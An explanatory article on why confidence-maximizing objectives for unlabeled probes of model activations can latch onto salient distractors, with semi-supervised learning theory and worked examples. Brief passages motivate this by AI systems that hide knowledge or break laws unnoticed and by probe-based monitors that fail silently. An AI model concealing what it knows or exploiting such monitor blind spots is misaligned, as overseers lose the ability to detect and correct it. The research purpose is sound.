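# How confidence-maximizing objectives can find the wrong structure in unlabeled model activations

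## What does it mean to find a category in model activations without labels?

Unsupervised probing means looking, without labeled examples, for a meaningful category such as "this statement is true" in the numbers that a neural network computes internally. One family of methods tries to divide the data into two groups so that a simple classifier can be confident about nearly every item. Engineers use the same kind of objective to adapt image classifiers to new cameras or new hospitals. The resulting groups sometimes match the category the user had in mind and sometimes match another property of the data, such as the layout of the text. The objective can give both results the same score.

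### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write the list for one token at one layer as a vector with d entries; in large models, d runs into the thousands. Researchers often keep only the vector for the last token of a text, so each text becomes a single point in d-dimensional space.

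A probe is a small classifier trained on these points while the network stays fixed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained probes on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. A probe on an early layer got 94% of test photographs wrong, while a probe on the last layer they measured got 31% wrong. Later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones, because they are computed from them, but a simple classifier can extract the information more easily. A good probe result therefore means that a property is easy to extract at that layer, not just that the activations contain it.

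The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and turns the resulting score z into a probability p with the sigmoid function:

z = w·x + b, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and 4.6 gives about 0.99. Negative scores give probabilities equally far below 0.5, so -2.2 gives about 0.1. The points with a score of 0 form a flat boundary through the space, and the probe splits the data along it. Multiplying both w and b by ten leaves the boundary in place but moves the predictions much closer to 0 and 1.

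Probes take little extra compute because the model already computes the activations when it runs. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on labeled examples to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now runs similar probes in public versions of Gemini.

### With labels, with a few, with none

In supervised training, every example comes with its correct answer. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to that answer. Assigning 0.9 to the correct answer gives a loss of 0.105, and assigning it 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, which raises the probability the classifier assigns to the correct answers.

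Semi-supervised training uses a large set of unlabeled data and labels for a small part, often 1 to 10 percent. Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020), in *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, stress that the unlabeled data help only if certain conditions hold. One is the cluster assumption, that points in the same dense group share a label. Unsupervised training uses no labels. The method is given the positions of the points but no information about what they mean, although people still choose the texts, the wording around them and the model layer.

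### Why anyone would give up labels

For film reviews nobody needs to. The case for label-free probes concerns questions on which human answers are missing or unreliable.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) noted in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human writing may reproduce common misconceptions, and that one trained on human ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. They reasoned that because truth is useful for predicting text, a model may represent it internally even when its output is false. They proposed looking for that representation directly with contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on opposite answers to the same question.

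A probe trained on statements that people have marked true or false can learn to detect what people judge true instead of what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond, and a second component, the "reporter", is trained on human answers to questions about what is happening in the vault. One possible reporter translates the system's internal information into an answer. Another predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give identical answers wherever the human labels are right, so those labels give no reason to prefer the first. Where the labels are wrong, they favor the second, because it reproduces the mistake. The argument applies to probes with little change, because a label of "true" in practice means that a person judged the statement true.

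There is some evidence that models can be more accurate than human labelers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. Five human annotators reached an estimated 60% accuracy. A language model reached 80% with labels that the researchers' algorithm had generated from the model's own predictions, as high as with the correct labels. The researchers could measure this accuracy only because the bloggers had stated their gender. The algorithm does not use a probe, so the result supports the reason for avoiding human labels more than it supports any particular method of reading activations.

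Labels are unavailable in the cases that motivate this work. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers have no ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think they themselves know. They use "knowledge" as shorthand for information about the world that the network encodes. But a language model is also likely to represent what people believe, and a search without labels can find that too.

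### Confidence as a training signal

A method without labels needs some other quantity to improve. A confidence objective is a loss that falls as predictions move toward 0 or 1, and the commonest is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a prediction. For two classes it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy, measured in nats when using the natural logarithm, is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.693. It falls to 0.325 at p = 0.9, 0.056 at p = 0.99, and zero at complete certainty. Entropy minimization adjusts the classifier until the average entropy of its predictions over the data is low.

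Unlike cross-entropy, entropy can be computed without labels. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9. Its cross-entropy is 0.105 if the true label is 1 and 2.303 if the true label is 0, so computing it requires the label. Entropy is the average of those two values, weighted by the probe's own probabilities: 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, noting that entropy depends on the model's predictions and not on annotations.

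Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the entropy H unchanged, so predictions of 0.99 and 0.01 for the same item have the same entropy. Minimizing entropy therefore gives a confident mistake the same score as an equally confident correct answer.

Much of the experience with this objective comes from outside language models. Domain adaptation adapts a classifier trained on a labeled source domain to a different target domain, where labels may not exist. Test-time adaptation updates a trained classifier on unlabeled inputs while it is in use. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) describes entropy minimization as the dominant objective in test-time adaptation. An adapted classifier starts with an advantage because it has already learned its classes from labeled data, whereas a label-free probe typically starts from random weights.

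### Two splits of the same reviews

An invented example shows what the objective does not determine. A dataset contains 500 favorable and 500 unfavorable film reviews. Half of each kind come from a website that prints everything in capital letters, so each of the four combinations has 250 reviews. The activations differ along just two directions. On the first, favorable reviews are at s = +1 and unfavorable ones at s = −1. On the second, reviews in capitals are at f = +3 and the rest at f = −3.

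The user wants to know whether the reviewer liked the film, so that is the target variable. The capitals are a salient feature, meaning that they separate the activations widely, whether or not the user is interested in them. They are also a distractor, because they are not the target. Here are four probes one could fit to these points.

| Probe | Score z | Reviews in the first group | Average entropy (nats) | Agreement with sentiment |
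|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4.6 × s | 500 | 0.056 | 100% |
| Sentiment, reversed | −4.6 × s | 500 | 0.056 | 0% |
| Capitals | 1.53 × f | 500 | 0.056 | 50% |
| Constant | 4.6 | 1,000 | 0.056 | 50% |

All four probes are equally confident. The reversed probe is the least worrying of the three failures because it has found the right groups and only swapped their names, which one reliable label would correct. Burns and colleagues met this ambiguity in their own method, whose loss does not determine which group means "yes", and in their evaluations they used whichever naming gave the higher accuracy. Renaming the groups would not fix the probe that detects capitals. Each of its groups contains 250 favorable and 250 unfavorable reviews, so it classifies sentiment no better than chance.

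The capitals probe also reaches its confidence with a third of the weight, because the points it has to separate are three times as far apart. With a weight of 1 on each direction, the sentiment probe would have an average entropy of 0.582 nats and the capitals probe 0.191. Salience in this sense refers to distances in the activations of one network at one layer, so it need not match what people find important or even notice.

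A target category can also fail to be salient when no other category competes with it. Wen and colleagues built a deliberately unfair test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their algorithm prompted the model only to judge which poem was better, and the resulting labels were no more accurate than guessing, since nothing ties a poem's quality to the sun. The model could surely have spotted the word if prompted to look for it.

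### Collapse and the wrong split

The constant probe in the table ignores the activations and gives every review the same answer. This failure is called collapse, and it is common in practice. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, report that entropy minimization often makes a model predict the same class for every image. Nielen and colleagues report results for a tumor classifier trained on tissue images from one hospital and adapted to images from another. Tumors made up 50.4% of the new images, but the classifier labeled 15.0% of them as tumors before adaptation and none afterwards. On a set of foggy photographs spanning 1,000 classes, 0.2% of the images belonged to the class "geyser". A different classifier assigned 25.5% to that class before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards.

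*ZeroSiam* (2025), a paper on preventing collapse, describes this drift toward one dominant class as a shortcut that lowers entropy but generalizes badly. It also lists a second shortcut, inflating the size of the scores. In the review example, raising the sentiment weight from 1 to 4.6 lowers the entropy from 0.582 to 0.056 without moving any review to the other group. The loss can therefore fall even when the classifier has learned nothing new about the data.

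Collapse is easy to detect without labels by counting how many predictions fall in each class. But someone has to do the count, and Nielen and colleagues warn that the failure may go unnoticed in a clinic. The count is also less informative when one class really is rare. If nearly all the programs in a collection are harmless, a detector that classifies every program as harmless will produce roughly the expected counts.

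The capitals probe passes the same check. It puts 500 reviews in each group, is confident about all of them, and would sort new reviews from the same sources just as consistently. Farquhar and colleagues produced a similar case with a real language model by adding one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Several label-free methods then tended to group the reviews by the added word. The researchers could tell because they knew which word they had added to each prompt and which reviews were favorable.

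Without that knowledge, the sentiment and capitals rows of the table differ only in the last column, which nobody can fill in. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) call such failures silent. Their example is a label-free method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method has found the wrong property, its users may learn this only when it fails catastrophically.

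## Why would rewarding confidence ever find a real category?

The usual argument for entropy minimization comes from work on classifiers that have at least a few labels. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) explains when it makes sense to reward a classifier for confidence on unlabeled points. The argument assumes that the classes barely overlap, and the labels can correct that assumption when it is false. A label-free probe relies on the same assumption without any labels to correct it.

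### From likelihood to an entropy penalty

Minimizing cross-entropy means choosing the weights θ that maximize the log-likelihood, the sum of ln P(y|x; θ) over points x with labels y. For an unlabeled point, we know only that it belongs to one of the classes. If there are two classes and the classifier gives the first probability p, the probability that the point belongs to one of them is p + (1 − p) = 1, so it adds ln 1 = 0 to the log-likelihood. This is true for every θ, so adding unlabeled points does not move the boundary, however many there are.

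(This holds only if labels are missing for reasons unrelated to the class. Grandvalet and Bengio's chapter in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), mentions opinion polls as an exception, since people who refuse to answer may lean toward the answer they are ashamed of.)

Learning from the unlabeled points therefore requires an assumption about how a point's position relates to its class. Grandvalet and Bengio concede that no such assumption suits every problem. They chose theirs by asking when unlabeled data are known to help. Earlier statistical work had shown, for some simple families of distributions, that an unlabeled point carries less information the more the classes overlap. So they assumed little overlap, and measured the overlap by the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about the class Y once the position X is known.

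The next step turns this assumption into a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before any labels come in. They wanted to assert that H(Y|X) is small on average and as little else as possible. The prior that does this is

P(θ) ∝ exp(−λ H(Y|X))

where λ is a positive number, larger when one assumes less overlap. Computing H(Y|X) exactly would take a model of how the inputs are distributed, which a classifier does not have. Grandvalet and Bengio substituted the entropy of the classifier's own predictions on the unlabeled sample. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and taking logs gives the quantity that training should maximize:

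C(θ) = [sum of ln P(y|x; θ) over labeled points] − λ × [sum of H(p) over unlabeled points]

Improving one of the two sums can worsen the other, and λ determines how much the entropy counts relative to the labeled log-likelihood. Suppose a shift of the boundary raises the prediction for one unlabeled point from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowers the probability of one correct label from 0.9 to 0.7. The entropy falls by 0.348 and the labeled log-likelihood falls by 0.251. The shift raises C at λ = 1 but lowers it at λ = 0.5, where the drop in entropy adds only 0.174 to C.

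The derivation gives the form of the penalty but no value for λ. *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation* (2020) objects that the entropy term is not itself a log-likelihood, so its weight relative to the labeled term can only be chosen by trial and error, which requires labels.

### How the penalty moves the boundary

The substitution in the derivation can fail because the average covers only the sampled points. A classifier whose output jumps between those points can have near-zero entropy at every one while its boundary passes through dense regions. Even a linear classifier can reach low entropy just by inflating its weights, as the film-review example showed. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy*, warn that the entropy term drives probabilities to 0 and 1 unless something enforces smoothness,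 and they added a penalty on large weights.

Once the weights have a limit, the main way left to lower the entropy is to move the boundary away from the points. The slope of the entropy with respect to a point's score z is −z × p(1 − p). It is zero for a point exactly on the boundary, −0.197 at a score of 1, and steepest, at −0.224, near a score of 1.5. It shrinks to −0.045 at 4.6 and −0.0005 at 10. Each point's entropy therefore falls as its score moves further from zero, and the points fairly close to the boundary have nearly all the influence on where the boundary moves.

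If a boundary has 100 points on one side at a score of +1 and 10 on the other at −1, moving it toward the 10, where the data are sparser, lowers the total entropy because the larger group has more effect on the total. In a wide gap between two equal groups, each group pushes the boundary away, and the pushes balance. If the boundary drifts toward one group, that group's push grows and sends it back, provided both groups have scores above about 1.5 in magnitude. With closer groups, the drift continues until the boundary has passed through one group and out the other side. In the review example, with a weight of 1 on each direction, only the capitals boundary would stay in place, because the capitals scores are ±3 and the sentiment scores are ±1.

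In their chapter in Chapelle and colleagues, Grandvalet and Bengio prove a result for two classes and a linear classifier. If a flat boundary can separate the labeled points, then as the limit on the weights grows without bound, the classifier that maximizes C approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, labeled or unlabeled. In other words, it finds the widest empty gap consistent with the labels. The theorem concerns the best possible solution, but training may stop at a worse one. For a simple linear classifier, the labeled part of the criterion has a single peak, and the entropy term adds others where training can get stuck.

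### Self-training is the same idea at λ = 1

Self-training is much older than this derivation, and *Semi-Supervised Learning via Compact Latent Space Clustering* (2018) traces it to 1965. In self-training, a classifier labels the unlabeled points it is most confident about, adds them to the training set as if a person had labeled them, and trains again.

Grandvalet and Bengio equate this procedure with their criterion at λ = 1, where an unlabeled point counts as much as a labeled one. Entropy is cross-entropy averaged over the classifier's own probabilities, so minimizing it trains the classifier on its own answers. The match is less exact when self-training rounds those answers to hard labels, because the loss for a prediction of 0.9 is then 0.105 instead of 0.325. But both losses push the score in the same direction and fall to zero at complete certainty.

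In the 2006 chapter's fitting procedure, λ connects the two. At each round, the procedure raises the classifier's current probabilities for the unlabeled points to the power 1/(1 − λ), rescales them to sum to 1, and uses the results as training targets. With λ = 0, a prediction of 0.7 stays at 0.7, so the classifier learns nothing new from it. With λ = 0.5 the target becomes 0.845, with λ = 0.8 it becomes 0.986, and as λ approaches 1 it becomes a hard label. Later methods use similar techniques. *MixMatch* (2019) describes training on hard labels taken from confident predictions as implicit entropy minimization, and also includes its own sharpening step.

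These targets exaggerate the classifier's initial predictions, which helps if the first few labels have put the boundary roughly in the right place. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Compact Latent Space Clustering* notes that early in a neural network's training, the entropy term can push points toward whichever side they started on. Grandvalet and Bengio recommended values of λ below 1, partly to limit the influence of the unlabeled points, and suggested raising λ slowly from zero so that the labels shape the boundary first.

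### What the simulations found

To see how much the penalty helps, Grandvalet and Bengio generated points from two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds in 50 dimensions, one for each class. The first was centered at (a, a, …, a) and the second at (−a, −a, …, −a). They varied a to change how much the clouds overlapped, so that the best possible classifier's error rate ranged from 1% to 20%. They used 50, 100 or 200 labeled points and between 1 and 100 times as many unlabeled ones. Together, these choices gave 75 settings, and they drew ten random samples for each. These are the error rates averaged over all settings.

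| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with the entropy penalty | 14.1% |
| Logistic regression on the labeled points only | 14.9% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 15.6% |
| Logistic regression with every label known | 10.4% |
| Best possible classifier | 7.7% |

Logistic regression is the same kind of linear classifier as the usual probe. The mixture model fits two Gaussian clouds to all the points, labeled and unlabeled. Its assumptions matched the data and it started from the true parameters, yet it did worst, because in 50 dimensions it has far more parameters to estimate. It overtook the entropy method only when there were 100 unlabeled points for every labeled one. When the researchers replaced 2% of the points with widely scattered outliers, the mixture model did worse than a classifier trained only on the labeled data, while the entropy method kept improving.

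The average gain from adding unlabeled data was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 4.5 from a full set of labels. The gain was modest, but it was largest where the classes barely overlapped, as the assumption predicts. In one setting with 50 labels and a best possible error of 5%, increasing the number of unlabeled points from 50 to 1,500 cut the error from 10.8% to 8.3%.

Rewarding confidence still helped with deep networks, at least on standard benchmarks. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with labels for only 4,000 of them. Adding entropy minimization to the strongest other method they tried lowered the error from 13.86% to 13.13%. Simply training the network on its own confident labels lowered the error from 20.26% to 17.78%.

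### When the clusters mislead

Grandvalet and Bengio's most informative experiment for label-free probing was one they ran as a check. They kept the two clouds but made the labels independent of them, assigning a point to the first class if its second coordinate was larger than its first. The true boundary therefore ran through the middle of both clouds, and the gap between them was unrelated to the class.

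The entropy method did about as well here as training on the labels alone. The mixture model got steadily worse with more unlabeled data. A third technique, which spreads labels between neighboring points, reached about 50% error, no better than guessing.

The entropy penalty itself was as wrong as the other two methods, and entropy minimization was robust to the misleading clusters only in the sense that the labels kept the penalty small. The researchers had chosen λ by cross-validation, which means hiding some of the labels, training with various values of λ, and keeping the value whose model best predicts the hidden labels. In this experiment the chosen values were close to zero, so the penalty had almost no effect.

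Without labels, the first sum in C disappears, leaving −λ times the entropy. Under a fixed limit on the weights, every positive λ gives the same ranking of possible classifiers, and λ = 0 ranks them all equal. Changing λ therefore can't recover the true boundary, and there are no labels to use for cross-validation. Minimizing entropy also favors the boundary between the clouds because fewer points lie near it. With a = 0.23, the value used in this experiment, only 11% of the points lie within half a unit of that boundary, compared with about 38% for the true one. A classifier that minimized entropy would either divide the points by cloud, and agree with the labels half the time, or collapse.

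Avoiding this may not take many labels. Oliver and colleagues calculated that estimating a classifier's error to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labeled examples, which is too many to fine-tune λ in most real applications. By the same formula, an estimate within 20 points takes about 50 examples, which is enough to tell a classifier with 8% error from one that is guessing. Someone still has to run this check, because unlabeled data can make a classifier worse than one trained without them, as Oliver and colleagues found when they mixed in unlabeled images from classes absent from the labeled set. They had not retuned their settings for the mismatch, and they note that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

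Grandvalet and Bengio also ran into a natural distractor. They had 375 photographs of faces showing seven expressions, and used labels for a tenth of them. Logistic regression misclassified 53.6% of the rest without the entropy penalty and 52.0% with it, a difference within the variation between runs. Methods that rely on the nearest photographs did much worse, at about 63%. The researchers attributed this to the collection having several pictures of each person, so that the photograph most similar to a given one was likely to show the same person with a different expression. They did not test this directly. If they are right, identity was more salient than expression in the raw pixels, and a method that relied on distances would have found a real category, but it would have been identity instead of expression.

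### The balance term

Without labels, entropy minimization is also prone to collapse, because a boundary outside the data has the widest margin. *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (Gomes, Krause and Perona, 2010) shows this on a toy dataset with three obvious clusters. Simply removing boundaries can lower the entropy term, and categories tend to disappear.

The standard remedy is older than the 2004 derivation. In 1991 Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, looked for a way to train any classifier on unlabeled data, either to discover clusters or to adapt an existing classifier to a slowly changing environment. They proposed that the predicted classes should carry as much information about the inputs as possible. The measure of this is mutual information, which for a classifier is the average over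 the data of

Σ p_k ln(p_k / m_k)

Here p_k is the probability of class k for one input, and m_k is the average of that probability over all inputs. Splitting the logarithm in two gives

I = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The first term, called the balance term, is the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when the classifier uses all classes equally often. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which should be low. Bridle and colleagues called the combined objective "firm but fair".

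For the four probes from the film-review example the objective comes out as follows, in nats.

| Probe | Balance term | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Sentiment, reversed | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Capitals | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Constant | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The balance term eliminates only the collapsed probe. The capitals probe still ties with the sentiment probe, as would any other confident division of the 1,000 reviews into two groups of 500. There are about 2.7 × 10^299 such divisions.

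Bridle and colleagues drew 30 points from a single round cloud with no clusters and trained a classifier to sort them into ten classes. The classifier cut the cloud into ten regions with roughly equal numbers of points, and became more confident as training went on. The researchers warned that any division that put each point entirely in one class and made the classes equal in size would be a global maximum of the objective, "regardless of whether it chopped the data into natural classes". They relied on a simple classifier to prevent this, because it cannot draw contorted boundaries.

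Gomes and colleagues built that requirement into the objective by subtracting a penalty on the size of the weights, and called the result regularized information maximization. On 1,400 photographs of faces, motorbikes, airplanes and T-shirts, the method matched the true categories best when it produced four clusters, and it did better than two of the three rival methods at every number of clusters. With a few labels added, it also did better than Grandvalet and Bengio's criterion, which has no balance term.

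The same paper also reports a weaker result that gets less attention. The researchers clustered 4,127 chemical compounds and compared the clusters with whether each compound was active in an anti-cancer screen. Their method did best of the four they tried, but none scored above about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give, so whatever structure the clusters reflected was almost unrelated to anti-cancer activity.

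A linear probe's simplicity gives less protection than it seems to. When activations have more dimensions than there are texts, a flat boundary can generally produce any division of the texts, so the protection has to come from the limit on the probe's weights. This limit favors divisions with wide gaps between the groups. *Discriminative Entropy Clustering* (2023) explicitly links this family of losses to clustering methods that maximize the margin. The limit on the weights rules out most of the 10^299 even splits, but not the one based on capitals.

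The balance term can also favor the wrong split. Suppose the class of interest, such as a rare kind of misconduct, contains only 5% of the items. A probe that separated them perfectly and with complete confidence would score 0.199, while any confident even split scores 0.693. Gomes and colleagues show how to replace the even split with other expected proportions, but the user then has to know those proportions, and any other equally common property fits them just as well.

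More recent work attributes the problem to mutual information itself. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (Ohl, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) compares two classifiers on a pair of Gaussian clouds. One has its boundary between the clouds, and the other has it in the wrong place but still divides the data evenly. As the boundaries become sharper, the difference between their mutual information scores goes to zero. *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025) considers the extreme case of a model that assigns each item to a cluster directly, without using its position. Maximizing mutual information then produces groups of equal size that are unrelated to the shape of the data.

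The alternative in the 2022 paper scores a split by how far apart its groups lie, so nearby points tend to stay together. This rules out arbitrary divisions. In its simplest version, the score depends on the distance between the groups' average positions. For the film reviews, that distance is 2 for a split by sentiment and 6 for one by capitals.

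## When do unlabeled data reveal the classes, according to theory?

Grandvalet and Bengio had to assume a link between a point's position and its class. Seeger's *Learning with labeled and unlabeled data* (2002) gives a short proof that unlabeled data are useless for learning the labeling rule unless such a link exists.

The proof separates two unknowns. One, μ, describes how the inputs are distributed. The other, θ, describes the rule that assigns labels to inputs. Suppose the two are independent a priori, so that learning μ would not change anyone's beliefs about θ. The probability of the data then splits into two factors:

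P(data | θ, μ) = P(labels | labeled inputs, θ) × P(all inputs | μ)

The unlabeled points appear only in the second factor, which does not contain θ. They therefore don't change beliefs about θ beyond what the labeled data imply, and neither would knowing μ exactly. Without labels, beliefs about θ remain the same as the prior.

The entropy penalty links μ and θ by treating boundaries with few points nearby as more plausible. Whether this link is justified may depend on the direction of causation. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, describe an analysis by Schölkopf and colleagues in which the inputs are informative about the labeling rule if the label causes them, as an illness causes symptoms, but not if they cause the label. A reviewer's opinion affects the words of the review, so film reviews are a case where the inputs are informative. But a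 website's house style also affects the text, so the same argument applies to the capitals.

### The cluster assumption

Under Seeger's version of the cluster assumption, two points should have the same label if some path between them passes only through regions of relatively high density. *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* (Rigollet, 2007) makes this precise. For a chosen density level t, the clusters are the connected pieces of the region where the input density is at least t. The assumption is that the best possible classifier gives the same label everywhere within a cluster.

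A cluster may contain some items of the other class, as long as they're in the minority at every point, and two clusters may share a label. Lowering t makes the clusters grow and merge, so the assumption becomes stricter. The user has to choose t.

The same data can satisfy the cluster assumption for one target and violate it for another. Suppose the reviews in the film-review example form four round Gaussian clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1, instead of sitting at exactly four points. The clouds for capitals and ordinary type are centered at +3 and −3, and the density halfway between them is about 1/45 of its peak. The clouds for favorable and unfavorable reviews are centered at +1 and −1, so close that they merge into a single hump. Any density threshold that separates the data into clusters therefore gives two, one for each style of type. The cluster assumption holds for capitals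 but not for sentiment, because the best sentiment boundary runs through the middle of both clusters.

When the assumption does hold, very few labels are needed. Rigollet analyzed a simple method that finds the clusters and gives each one the majority label of the labeled points inside it. If the clusters are known exactly, its error exceeds the best possible error by at most

2 × e^(−nδ²/2)

where n is the number of labels and δ is a lower limit on how much each cluster contributes: its share of the data times the average lead of the majority label. For two equal clusters in which 90% of the items have the majority label, δ = 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. The bound is then 0.037 for 50 labels and 0.0007 for 100. For zero labels it is 2, which is no guarantee at all, since an error rate can't exceed 1.

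In practice the clusters have to be estimated from the unlabeled points, which adds an error that shrinks as the number of points grows. The bound also covers only the dense regions. The assumption doesn't constrain the classes elsewhere, and Rigollet notes that unlabeled points cannot speed up learning there. Seeger worried that even within the dense regions, the assumption usually fails somewhere. With a few labels, we may find that a cluster needs splitting even though no sparse region runs through it.

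### If each class is one component

Castelli and Cover had already found the same exponential rate in the 1990s under a stronger assumption. They modeled the data as a mixture of two distributions, one for each class. Such a mixture is identifiable if the overall distribution of the points determines its components uniquely. Sinha and Belkin (2007), in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, restate the result for l labeled and u unlabeled points. The excess error is the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/u and a term that shrinks like e^(−Dl), where

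D = −ln[ 2√(η(1 − η)) × ∫ √(p₁(x) p₂(x)) dx ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the two components, and η is the proportion of points from the first. D is larger when the components overlap less. For two equally common Gaussian components with a standard deviation of 1 and centers a distance Δ apart, D equals Δ²/8. Each additional label then divides the second term by about 7.4 when Δ is 4, but by only about 1.6 when Δ is 2.

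The theorem leaves little for the labels to determine because it assumes that the two densities are already known. The only unknowns are how common each class is and which density belongs to which class. Seeger points out that matching densities to classes requires labels even when both class regions have been identified perfectly. For the same reason, unlabeled data can't distinguish the sentiment probe from its reversed version.

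A theorem by Ratsaby and Venkatesh, restated by Sinha and Belkin, covers two equally common Gaussian clouds in d dimensions without assuming that their densities are known. The learner must now locate the clouds from the unlabeled points, and the first term becomes d/u^(1/3). If d grows tenfold, keeping this term constant takes a thousand times as many unlabeled points, which matters for activations with thousands of entries.

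Sinha and Belkin studied the case where the components only roughly match the classes. If the mismatch has size ε, the error falls exponentially with the number of labels, l, until it is within about ε of the best possible. After that it falls only as 1/√l, and beyond a certain point more unlabeled data do not restore the fast rate. This is reassuring when ε is small, but for the film reviews it is not small. The best fit with two Gaussians has one component for reviews in capitals and one for reviews in ordinary type, and neither resembles the distribution of favorable reviews.

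Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, object that results of this type rest on the assumption that the data contain "only one natural distinction". They wanted a theory for data, such as documents, that people could reasonably classify in several ways.

### How wide the gap has to be

Even if the clusters match the classes, the sample may be too small to show them. In *Unlabeled data*, Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008) worked out when this happens by comparing the gap between clusters with the typical distance between neighboring points. For n points in a d-dimensional cube of side 1, that distance is roughly n^(−1/d). A gap much narrower than this is hard to tell from an ordinary space between points.

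Their main result is about predicting a number that varies smoothly within each region but may jump between regions. The table gives the rate at which the squared error shrinks for n labeled and m unlabeled points, leaving out constants and logarithms. A higher α means a smoother target.

| Gap between clusters | Error with unlabeled data | Best error guarantee from labels alone | Do unlabeled data help? |
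|---|---|---|---|
| Wider than the labeled spacing, n^(−1/d) | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | No |
| Between the labeled and unlabeled spacings | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | n^(−1/d) | Yes |
| Narrower than the unlabeled spacing, m^(−1/d) | n^(−1/d) | n^(−1/d) | No |
| Negative: overlap wider than the unlabeled spacing | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | n^(−1/d) | Yes |

With 100 labeled points in two dimensions, the spacing between them is 0.1. If the gap is 0.3, the labeled points already show it, so the unlabeled points add nothing. If the gap is 0.01, only a larger unlabeled sample can show it, and with α = 2 the error then shrinks like n^(−2/3) instead of n^(−1/2). The last row holds because in this model the density jumps where two clusters begin to overlap, and a large unlabeled sample makes the jump visible.

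For classification, the gain can be even larger. If the data lie in two separate regions with different majority labels, knowing the regions makes the error fall exponentially with n, while without that knowledge it may fall only as n^(−1/d). However, this exponential rate requires m to grow exponentially with n.

The weak point is the amount of unlabeled data required. The table assumes that m is far larger than n^(2d), which for 100 labels means far more than 10^8 points in two dimensions and 10^40 in ten. In 1,000 dimensions, the formula puts the spacing of a million points at 0.986, almost the full width of the cube. A linear probe does not face quite the same problem, because it fits only flat boundaries and the activations may vary mainly along a few directions, but these differences also mean that the guarantee does not apply to it.

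*When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) also disputes whether the comparison is fair. It points out that the second row compares the two learners on problems chosen to suit the sample sizes, with gaps just wide enough for the learner with unlabeled data and too narrow for the one without. For any fixed gap, adding labels eventually moves the problem into the first row. Göpfert and colleagues accept the improvement for clusters that overlap by at least a fixed amount, and they construct other fixed sets of problems in which unlabeled data make the error fall exponentially instead of like 1/√n. So unlabeled data can bring real gains, but the problems that show this are carefully chosen.

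### Without an assumption about the labels

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) instead assumed nothing about how labels relate to density. They gave the semi-supervised learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution, as if it had seen infinitely many unlabeled points.

The simplest case Ben-David and colleagues consider is a threshold on a line, with every point to the left in one class and every point to the right in the other. Labeled examples narrow the threshold down to the interval between the last known point of the first class and the first known point of the second. A learner with only labels can put the threshold at one end of this interval. A learner that also knows the distribution of the data can put it where half of the interval's probability lies on each side. To get the error below 1% with 95% confidence, the first learner needs at most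 300 labels and the second at most 185. The ratio between these bounds approaches 2 as the required confidence rises, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that no semi-supervised method can do substantially better.

This is true for every smooth distribution, including one with two obvious clusters. The proof stretches the dense parts of the line and squeezes the sparse ones, which makes any smooth distribution uniform while keeping every threshold a threshold. A nearly empty gap between two clusters shrinks to almost nothing. So if the threshold could be anywhere, knowing about the gap helps no more than knowing that the data are uniform.

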